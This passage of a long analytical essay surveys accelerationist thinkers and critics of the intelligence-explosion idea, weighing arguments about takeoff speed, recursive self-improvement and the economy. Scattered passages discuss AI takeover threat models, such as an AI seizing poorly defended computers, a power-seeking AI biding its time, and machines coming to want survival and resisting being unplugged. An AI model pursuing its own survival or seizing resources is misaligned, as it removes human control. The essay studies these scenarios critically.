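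Verdon defended his measure in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the podcast of the physicist Steve Hsu. When people ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he replies that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. He prefers to judge a form of life by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. This is better than entropy alone, because a fire that soon goes out would do badly on it. But measuring how much energy a civilisation uses doesn't show that using more is better, and suffering matters to those who suffer even though physicists have no unit for it.

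### Markets as a form of intelligence

Verdon then applies his principle to groups. He calls states and companies "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and he expects resources to flow to those most useful to civilisation. He therefore considers capitalism a form of intelligence, because it keeps reorganising society to find and use whatever is valuable. He credits Land in a footnote with emphasising this view. Verdon calls the limit of this adaptation the "technocapital singularity" and wants to reach it sooner.

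Like Land, he thinks nobody can steer the process from above. Society is too chaotic for planners to manage with incomplete information and simple models. This is a good argument against detailed planning, but it also counts against confident forecasts of what happens if people leave the process alone.

Verdon's argument for competition relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an industry double every year and half stay the same size. If the two halves start out equal, the industry grows by 50 per cent in the first year. The fast firms then make up two-thirds of it, so it grows by 67 per cent in the second. If every firm grew by 50 per cent, the industry's growth would stay at 50 per cent. He concludes that regulation slows progress by making everyone behave alike.

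Fisher's fitness means success at multiplying, which need not be good for anyone else. The argument also depends on a failure removing only the member that failed. In the 2023 discussion, Verdon gave the example of the Covid pandemic, when American states tried different policies and could learn from one another's results. A state that chose badly did not destroy the others. AI-risk writers fear a mistake that nobody survives, and variety offers little protection against that, since more experiments bring more chances to make it. Verdon conceded that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but he thought the potential gains justified it.

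### Consciousness and successors

Verdon says consciousness appears when intelligence passes some threshold of scale and organisation. He tells people not to worry about "zombies", highly intelligent machines with no inner life, because evolution would favour conscious ones. He offers no evidence for either claim. If experience uses energy and adds nothing to performance, then by his own principle, competition would probably remove it, as Alexander fears. Verdon also calls capitalism an intelligence that works on a larger scale than any person, but he does not claim that it feels anything, so his best example of a higher intelligence may have no inner life.

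He doesn't expect intelligence to remain human. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that consciousness will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. He calls himself a post-humanist, but attributes this view only to "parts of e/acc". He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and says that if every ancestral species had feared its successors, people would not exist.

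People today benefit from their ancestors having given way, but the ancestors did not, and *Homo erectus* might reasonably have objected to being replaced. Verdon also contrasts his view with an attempt to keep humanity in its present state forever, which is easier to attack than the wish that whatever comes next should include people and their descendants.

### Andreessen's upward spiral

In the 2023 discussion, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tried to summarise Land's history of capitalism. In his version, companies were crude artificial intelligences made of people and machines, and engineers would now start building AI "the real way". He added that in Land's view the machine had enslaved mankind. When another speaker said that capitalism "keeps giving", Andreessen replied, "It's actually good."

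Later that year, Andreessen (2023) presented this reversal as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among more than fifty "patron saints". He describes an upward spiral in which new technology lowers prices, people spend the money they save on other things, and entrepreneurs invent more to meet people's endless wants. He also wants to put intelligence and energy in a positive feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", and he expects an intelligence takeoff.

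The spiral resembles Land's circuit of trade and industry, but Land called mankind the circuit's temporary host, while Andreessen says the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He imagines the population growing to 50 billion or more and people settling other planets.

Andreessen supports his optimism with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by buying most things from others. He says this guarantees high employment however good the technology. The principle does imply that people would still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to live on. If a machine can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for ten cents, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than ten cents for it. Andreessen also wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", which would lower the price of human thinking.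 He can answer that other goods would become cheap too, but this is enough only if food, housing and energy get cheaper about as fast as thinking. The machines would also need energy and land.

Andreessen's case against caution has a similar gap. He argues that AI could cure diseases, so slowing it down would cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". AI-risk writers expect the cures too. They disagree with him about how many people an uncontrolled machine might kill, and he leaves those deaths out of his count. He lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign of demoralisation, but doesn't answer the arguments for it.

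There is also some uncertainty about whether the spiral depends on human effort. Andreessen defines accelerationism as the deliberate promotion of technology "to ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns. That law was supposed to describe what technology does anyway. Andreessen evidently thinks people could prevent its fulfillment, which fits his fear of stagnation better than it fits Land's belief that the process escaped human control long ago.

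### What they kept and what they reversed

| | Land | Verdon | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What feeds on itself | Trade, industry and technology | Matter, life and markets, as they adapt to capture energy | Markets and invention, then intelligence and energy |
| Can governments steer it? | No, though they can obstruct it | No, and trying slows it down | No, and trying makes people poorer |
| Whom it serves | Itself | Civilisation, in whatever body | Human beings |
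| What happens to people | They are a temporary host | They may merge with machines, change or give way | They multiply and stay in charge |

Both men kept Land's feedback loop and his distrust of planners. Verdon also shares Land's liking for small competing states. In another footnote he suggests an archipelago of them, though he credits the idea of the "network state" to the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. The largest change is the promise of a reward. Land offers his readers none for helping the process, whereas Verdon told his listeners in 2023 that the techno-capital machine would reward anyone who created something useful for it, and gave Elon Musk as an example.

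Vincent Le thinks effective accelerationism kept little of Land's thought. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes his June 2026 essay, which says Land's ideas "radically diverge" from the accelerationism now in fashion. This is truer of Andreessen than of Verdon, who accepts that humans may not last but thinks their successors will carry on something valuable.

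### Land in San Francisco

Land became a celebrity in the same circles. Spike listed articles about him in the Financial Times and several magazines in 2025, including one in Tablet that called him the most important name in Silicon Valley that readers had never heard of. Matthew d'Ancona describes how the occult researcher Conrad Flynn said on Tucker Carlson's popular podcast that Land was "huge in Silicon Valley" and believed that AI developers were building the demons of the Book of Revelation.

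VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a party that welcomed Land to San Francisco, held in a mansion said to belong to David Holz, the founder of the AI image company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes and Curtis Yarvin, the blogger who had inspired Land's book *The Dark Enlightenment* and whom Land was meeting for the first time. Land talked about simulation theory and the inevitability of death. He told the guests that he would still love to see the world broken up into microstates, but didn't think anyone would see it soon. One guest, the podcaster Justin Murphy, complained afterwards that Land and Yarvin were always so negative, even though their side now had AI, crypto and power.

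The party shows that Land is fashionable, but that is weak evidence that he has changed how anyone builds AI. Ideas like his may also come from elsewhere. In 2025 Musk wrote that humanity increasingly looked like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) connects the remark with Land, but in 1993 Moravec had already compared people to the discarded stage of a rocket. Land told The Spectator that Musk's views contained "an extraordinary contradiction", because Musk had warned against superintelligence while believing that people almost certainly live in a simulation.

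### Verdon in 2026

In his interview with Hsu, Verdon said that every AI laboratory had been a "doomer lab" when he came to the San Francisco area a little over three years earlier, so he had set out to provide an opposing ideology. He now wanted to talk to his opponents and hoped for a synthesis of the two views. He recorded the interview at a conference in Berkeley that many AI-risk writers attend.

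He had also adopted the idea of hyperstition from Land's circle. He argued that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and compared them with researchers who study dangerous viruses until one escapes. The comparison is partly fair, since people who test for a dangerous ability sometimes have to create it. But laboratories can also have accidents that nobody anticipated, and people who stop thinking about accidents have no reason to install safety equipment.

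Verdon was calmer than Andreessen about human survival. He said that people who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and die out, while those who change quickly will lose touch with what they were. Taylor described a similar drift in the values of minds that become more intelligent. Verdon expected that some people would alter their genes, some would merge with machines, and some minds would have no connection with humans. He wanted people and AIs to live in symbiosis, which would require them to care about each other's survival.

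Verdon worried most about a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. AI-risk writers fear the same gap, but many of them would restrict access to the most powerful systems, while Verdon wants to spread them through open-source software. In 2023 he predicted that developers working in the open would beat the large laboratories "in the end". Three years later he complained that Anthropic was close to building a single dominant AI although the market didn't want one. That complaint fits poorly with his view that markets direct capital to what is useful, because investors and customers had paid for the company's growth.

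Verdon also reassured Hsu that today's machines have little or no interest in surviving. They start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. Omohundro would reply that almost any goal gives a capable enough planner a reason to survive. Verdon's own theory suggests something similar, since he holds that every system tries to maximise its persistence and that competition favours those that succeed. He allowed that machines might come to want to survive, and warned that people who threatened to unplug them would then provoke a conflict.

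## Which singularitarians and AI-risk writers doubt the explosion?

Several people who took the intelligence explosion seriously, including some who helped spread the idea, have argued against parts of it. Max More, who co-founded the Extropians' journal, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that self-improvement would keep speeding up, and Vinge once worked out what might follow if the explosion never began. Hanson, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano and the engineer Jacob Cannell accept that AI could change the world quickly, but doubt that a single project would do it in days or weeks. Most of these writers still regard AI as dangerous.

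### More's surge

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange on Kurzweil's website, More distinguished three meanings of "Singularity", much as Yudkowsky did five years later. Of these, he expected a surge, in which technology would keep accelerating and end the human condition within a historically short time, but the rate of change need not come near infinity. People would become posthuman in stages, probably gaining very long lives before superintelligence.

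Max More thought most forecasts ignored economics and culture. Businesses had used computers for decades, but the effect on productivity became evident only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around them. He also thought voters and churches might turn against rapid change. He put the posthuman transition somewhere between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

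Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends, and that laws and ethical objections were like stones in a river, which the water flows around. His reply addresses the worry about culture better than the one about slow adoption. But slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy more than it limits self-improvement, because a laboratory that uses AI to design better AI doesn't have to wait for other companies to reorganise.

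Kurzweil thought a surge was compatible with his own exponential curves, but the kind Max More expected by 2012 clearly wasn't. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes More as expecting "a Surge which might trail off", or perhaps a series of them, because different technologies would not all take off together. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology levels off, but he expected another to take over each time.

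More also had a moral objection. He knew advocates of life extension who did not exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time, and he feared that "Passive Singularitarians" would treat the Singularity as salvation that other people would deliver.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge's doubts concerned software. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined that nobody ever works out how to program a mind. Engineers keep writing larger systems to exploit faster machines, and the systems fail more and more spectacularly. Customers lose interest in chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends although no physical limit has stopped it. Research on new materials then stagnates too, partly because scientists no longer get better computers, and by 2040 the Singularity has still not happened.

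In Vinge's scenario the feedback loop runs in reverse, with bad software holding back hardware and weak hardware holding back research. So far this has not happened. Engineers found that they could train neural networks instead of writing every rule by hand, and the networks made use of as much computing power as anyone could supply. Something like Vinge's scenario could still occur if making networks larger stopped improving them.

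Vinge told the audience that he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he had also allowed for a soft takeoff that lasts for years, with people disagreeing about when it began and ended.

He didn't think a world without the Singularity would be safer. Nuclear war could still kill civilisation, especially if environmental stress made governments more desperate, and he found cycles of collapse and recovery more plausible than a long golden age. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and much longer lives, so that some people would remember the distant past and expect to see the distant future.

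### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) is the fullest philosophical attack on the self-improvement loop itself. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

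Thorstad compares this with a population forecast. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

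He gives five reasons for doubt. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Physical limits stop growth, as they are stopping transistors from shrinking now that some are only about ten atoms across. Intelligence may also rise much more slowly than computing power. Transistors per chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

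Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis partly by citing Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, cannot show that returns will hold up over many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since Turing presumably had cleverer contemporaries who could not have designed a computer. Against Bostrom, Thorstad argues that improving a brain emulation or using more training data might well bring quick gains at first, but that nothing shows the gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion.

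In the growth model for AI software, progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, which weakens Thorstad's point about ideas. His main example even supports his opponents. Chip researchers, he notes, became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while capacity kept doubling every two years. Keeping up that pace took eighteen times the effort, so about four doublings of effort produced about twenty-one doublings of capacity. That makes r, the returns to research, about 5. If the output of chip research had automatically supplied more chip researchers, the result could have been runaway growth. The returns would not have stayed that high forever, though, and Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's Law to end this decade or think it already has.

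Whether the gains look slow depends on the scale used to measure them. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a given opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and one candidate is METR's length-of-task measure, which Tadepalli relies on.

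His argument about bottlenecks is the strongest. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole would run at most ten times faster. That would be a very large speedup for research, but not an endless one. Whitfill and Wu looked for such a bottleneck in computing power and got two estimates that point in opposite directions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still puts compute shortages first among the best evidence against acceleration, followed by rapidly diminishing returns and dependence on data.

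In a 2022 working paper written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but in the published version he calls them undersupported. The milder wording fits his evidence better, since he shows that advocates have not proved their case but not that the returns must be too low.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Thorstad calls sustained acceleration extraordinary, but Hanson thinks the economy has accelerated sharply before. By his estimates, it doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump as large as either would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore accepts that growth could become very fast, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one small group could get so far ahead that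 it took over the world.

They argued about this on a blog in late 2008, in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

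Hanson's real-world example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Hanson thought that if any small group could have become dominant by improving its own tools, it was this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer.

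Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He focused on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor itself. A mouse helps an engineer work but does not alter the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that changes its own design alters the mind doing the work. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams do.

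Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was the human brain. Chimpanzees have broadly similar brains but no science or industry, so a fairly small change in design had an enormous effect, and the other apes could not copy it. Hanson pointed to a different trend. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but far more competitors survived the arrival of farming and industry. He put this down mainly to information leaking more easily, since a successful farmer's neighbours could see what he was growing.

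Hanson also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that would prevent this, such as shared standards and firms owning parts of one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He thought AI projects with different values would share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists, and that one AI might seize the internet's poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs.

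Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed since 1998. In one of that year's posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's idea of a few big wins by suggesting that progress in AI depends on "lots of little insights" that take years of reading and experience to gather. They still disagreed in 2011, when they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of the new world than the first farmers or industrialists had, and Hanson argued against him. The audience shifted slightly towards Hanson and ended almost evenly split. Afterwards Hanson wrote that the key question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are.

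The AI systems built since then fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's in most respects. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is close to Hanson's view that a mind needs a great deal of content, and several companies learned to build comparable models. Yudkowsky's institute set out to write a program that would rewrite its own code, but no small team has succeeded with that approach.

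But Hanson had also defended Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and that approach lost to general methods that learn for themselves. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the trend in Go although it contained little new technology. None of these systems designed its successor without human help while its makers were building up their lead, so they don't test Yudkowsky's central claim about recursivity.

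### Christiano's slow takeoff

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument with a 2018 post. He defined slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and doubles over eight years before it doubles in two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in eight requires about 9 per cent. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes more than twenty years.

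Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only by comparison. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. Many readers also took "slow" to mean that powerful AI was a long way off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier.

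Christiano reasons that because a worse version of something is easier to build, somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The weaker AI will be nearly as useful, and will already have transformed the economy by the time the stronger one arrives. Likewise, weaker systems will improve AI slowly before stronger ones do it quickly. He thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

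He considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against his view, but it doesn't convince him. Evolution selected apes for leaving descendants, not for building power stations, so the ability to build them could appear suddenly as a side effect. Engineers, by contrast, will try to make every AI as useful as they can, so they will not miss a large gain in usefulness for long.

When the two men debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker version always comes first, but he denied that it has to matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, and the prototypes didn't fly 80 per cent as well as it did. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, changed much less in biology than the second did. He also argued that regulation and habit delay the economic effects of inventions, so designing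 a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't get it to patients much sooner. He expected economic growth to continue at about its usual rate until a machine killed everyone.

He also answered the point about evolution. Evolution found a small change that brought a very broad increase in ability, so engineers could find one too. This shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that engineers would reach it before less general systems had changed the economy.

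So far, economic growth can't settle the dispute. The economy is nowhere near doubling in four years, but Christiano did not claim it would be by now, and Yudkowsky expects growth to look normal until the end. Output may also be the wrong measure, because people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up. Christiano is less certain than his reputation suggests, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

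### Cannell and the efficiency of the brain

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its computation. If so, a machine could greatly outdo it without using more power. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, calls this a basic error. He argues that a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, does something like a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch. Chips are approaching the limits of miniaturisation and still haven't overtaken the brain in efficiency. He also doesn't expect a superintelligence to invent much better microscopic machines, because living cells already copy DNA using nearly the least energy that physics allows.

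Cannell makes a similar claim about software. In his view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain running a general learning method that AI researchers have largely rediscovered, and its intelligence depends mostly on the amount of computation used in training. He estimates that thirty years of human learning take between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, and that neural networks trained with that much computation already capture much but not all of human intelligence. An AI that read its own code would therefore find few ways to greatly reduce the computation it needs.

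Without such savings, each round of self-improvement would need a longer training run. In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. A million chips working together perfectly would perform about 10²⁶ operations a day, his highest estimate for training a human-level system. If training a system at the next level took ten times as many operations, it would occupy all the chips for more than a week.

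Readers on LessWrong objected to the energy argument because brains have to fit inside skulls and run on food, while a company can build a computer the size of a factory and connect it to a power station. One reader recalled a comparison with birds, which may use less energy per mile than a jet but can't carry passengers across an ocean. Cannell had conceded that energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI, although he expected its share of the cost to rise. With that concession, his argument still counts against a takeoff in days, because factories take time to build, but it doesn't rule out machines far surpassing people over several years.

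Cannell's claim about software is open to more doubt. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill started from a similar figure for human learning but concluded that software could still become vastly more efficient than the brain. Cannell replies, in effect, that evolution repeatedly produced similar designs over hundreds of millions of years, which suggests that much better ones are rare. But evolution was limited to living cells and did not select brains for their ability to do AI research.

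### Why most of them still worry

Much of the case for danger doesn't depend on speed, and Cannell expects people to lose out gradually. Machines would take most well-paid intellectual work, people might keep jobs for a while because human bodies are efficient general-purpose robots, and eventually many would no longer be able to afford the technology that kept them alive. He thinks a power-seeking AI would have little reason to attack openly, since it doesn't age and can wait. But he expects language models to think in recognisably human ways because they learn from human writing, which makes him more hopeful than Yudkowsky about their goals.

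A gradual change can also be too fast for people to manage. Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and that clearly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which has continuous slopes that nobody should try to ski down.

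These doubts change what people should prepare for. If Christiano is right, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, though they will be doing so in a world that AI has already disrupted. Hanson advised people who fear domination by one competitor to encourage whatever keeps competitors level, including shared standards, leaks of information and antitrust law. Yudkowsky objected that an all-powerful mind might be perfectly friendly, so a large lead wouldn't necessarily be a disaster.

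None of the surviving doubters seems to have publicly reversed his position in 2025 or 2026. Thorstad doubts the explosion most and worries least about superintelligence. In the Into AI Safety podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argues for working on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead of speculative far-future scenarios. That is a reasonable response to warnings that depend on runaway growth, but Cannell's scenario of slow economic defeat doesn't depend on it.

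## Which accelerationists doubt the explosion?

Some of the people keenest to speed up AI doubt that one system will suddenly improve itself beyond everyone else's reach. They include Guillaume Verdon of effective accelerationism, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, and the investor David Sacks. Most of the AI-risk writers who share that doubt still worry about AI, but the accelerationists treat their doubt as a reason to keep speeding up AI development.

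### Verdon's single exponential

In a December 2023 podcast interview (Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon said he wasn't sure he believed in a fast takeoff and expected "just one big exponential". He reasoned that success in AI attracts more people, money and intelligence to the work, which brings more success. He was ruling out hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, as happens in the simple growth model when r is above 1.

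Nothing in this feedback loop keeps the doublings regular. In his 2026 interview on Manifold, Verdon said that progress depends on how many highly intelligent minds are running in parallel, each with an occasional stroke of genius. Suppose a thousand machine minds have ten good ideas a year. If each idea makes room for ten more minds, their number grows by 10 per cent a year, and the rate is the same for two thousand minds. But if each idea lets the same computers run 1 per cent more minds, a thousand minds grow by about 10 per cent a year and two thousand by more than 20 per cent. On that assumption, Verdon's account of progress leads to the hyperbolic curve he rejects, unless ideas get harder to find quickly enough to cancel the effect.

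He also argues that a civilisation's growth can't become infinite on any date, because nothing travels faster than light and so it can gather resources only from a region that widens at a limited speed. This is true, but the same limit rules out endless exponential growth, because the volume within reach grows only with the cube of the time elapsed. The limit is also too remote to matter this century.

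Verdon's argument about information is better. He had spent nearly a decade using AI to engineer matter, and he thought it much harder than people assume when they expect a human-level machine to start building microscopic robots. Such a machine would need a great many samples, either from nature or from simulations so accurate that they take a lot of computing. This is a strong reason to doubt a sudden leap in physical technology, but a weaker reason to doubt a self-improvement loop in software, where the experiments run on computers.

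Verdon said on Manifold that people who expected a machine to improve itself overnight hadn't understood the thermodynamic limits to computation. Those limits exist, but his business depends on today's computers being far from them. He is developing chips that he says will give 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He thinks the present boom will level off for a while because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power it, and he expects computers based on physics to start the next one. He admitted that he was biased. New chips take years to design and manufacture, so his argument supports a slow takeoff better than it supports a low ceiling on machine intelligence.

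### Many minds instead of one

Verdon also doubts that a single mind would dominate. He asked Fridman to imagine a company in which ten thousand people report to one chief executive. Even an AI in that job, he argued, would struggle to combine all their reports, predict what the whole company would do and direct it. Real companies have layers, in which programmers adjust their code during the day, a manager with five programmers checks on each about once a week, and people higher up look at longer periods. Verdon had seen the same pattern in quantum computing, where layered, local error correction works best and a central method can bring down the whole system if it fails. He expects AI to break up into smaller systems that communicate.

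This is a good argument about how to organise a large intelligence, but it doesn't show that power would be divided. A company with six layers of management still has one set of owners, and a laboratory could arrange a million copies of one model in a hierarchy. The copies would check one another's power only if they had different aims or answered to different people.

Verdon seems to accept that competition needs help. When Fridman suggested that one company might make a big leap and dominate the market, Verdon answered that keeping open-source AI close behind the leaders would prevent this. On Manifold he warned that very big wars could result if each country had its own all-powerful AI. He would have less reason to worry if large minds were bound to lose to groups of small ones.

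### The edge of the black hole

Verdon still wants to reach a technocapital singularity, but the notes he published as Beff Jezos call it an "asymptotic limit", which a curve approaches but never reaches. It therefore has no date, and smooth exponential growth is enough to move towards it. He also told Fridman that e/acc's goal is for the combined machine of people, technology, capital and ideas to become self-aware and engineer its own growth. He therefore rejects a sudden loop inside one project but accepts recursive self-improvement by a whole civilisation.

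On Manifold, Verdon called the singularity "a coordinate singularity", meaning one that comes from the system used to describe something and not from the thing itself. All lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, but the ice there is ordinary. The edge of a black hole looks singular to someone hovering outside it, while someone falling through notices nothing special. He meant that human-level AI looks like a dramatic threshold only because people measure intelligence against their own.

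This is a fair objection to the idea that something must suddenly happen at the human level. But the edge of a black hole is also the point of no return, even if the fall is smooth. The comparison fits the gradual loss of human control that Jacob Cannell expects at least as well as it fits Verdon's optimism.

### Mechanize and the whole economy

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize in 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI models, and aims to automate the entire economy. Mechanize estimates the wages at stake at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, according to Fortune.

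Besiroglu and Erdil find an intelligence explosion implausible, yet they expect the economy to double every year or two once machines can do all the work. They don't expect full automation soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in their company, asked them why it should take another thirty years to automate all remote work. Erdil stressed that he meant literally all of it, and Besiroglu said he would take five years, or 20 per cent, off Erdil's predictions.

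In their feedback loop, machines produce more machines. Suppose an economy needs $3 of buildings and equipment to produce $1 of goods a year. Adding equipment now brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to use it. If machines did all the work and all the output went into making more machines, the economy would grow by a third each year and double in about two and a half years. To double every year, it would need equipment that produced its own value in a year.

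A physicist interviewed by Forethought made a more detailed estimate from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He found that an economy with free labour could double roughly once a year, even under heavy regulation. No machine in this loop has to be more intelligent than the last, so the loop is closer to Hanson's economy of copied brains than to Good's explosion.

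The founders don't think software research alone could cause an explosion, because researchers also need experiments, and experiments need computers that somebody has to manufacture. They think automating programming is valuable mainly because employers pay programmers so much. If programmers earned 5 per cent of all American wages, for example, free programming would save about $900 billion a year. This would be a fortune for whoever sold it, but the economy would gain that 5 per cent only once, and growth wouldn't keep accelerating.

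The comparison with wages works for a programmer who writes payroll software, but it may not hold for one who improves AI, because better AI can do the next round of improvement. The published estimates of r don't show whether that loop would accelerate, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop it. The founders may well be right, but the evidence doesn't rule out a software explosion.

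They also thought AI had a long way to go. In May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that models already beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks but fell far short of replacing them, and that engineers had to keep AI agents "on a very short leash". The following year, an advertisement in Manifold's programme notes credited Mechanize with contributing to a "breakthrough in coding capabilities" and said its customers included the top AI laboratories.

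An advertisement is poor evidence of how much the company contributed, but if the customers are as described, Mechanize is helping laboratories automate the skill that AI research relies on. This does no special harm if the founders are right about software, but otherwise it helps bring about the explosion they consider implausible.

People who had seen Epoch as an ally in AI safety were angry. According to Fortune, Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with many of the arguments that Besiroglu and Erdil gave Patel, though he also found many excellent points.

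### Sacks and the missing takeoff

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post with approval. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were scoring about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in skills such as coding or mathematics. He counted five American companies competing at the frontier. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarises his main message as competing models spreading power out.

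His evidence counts against the prediction that one company would have pulled away by then, but many AI-risk writers had not made that prediction. Christiano expected gradual progress, and Yudkowsky's argument is about machines that redesign themselves. Sacks himself wrote that models couldn't set their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and human checking, so they were not yet running the self-improvement loop without human help.

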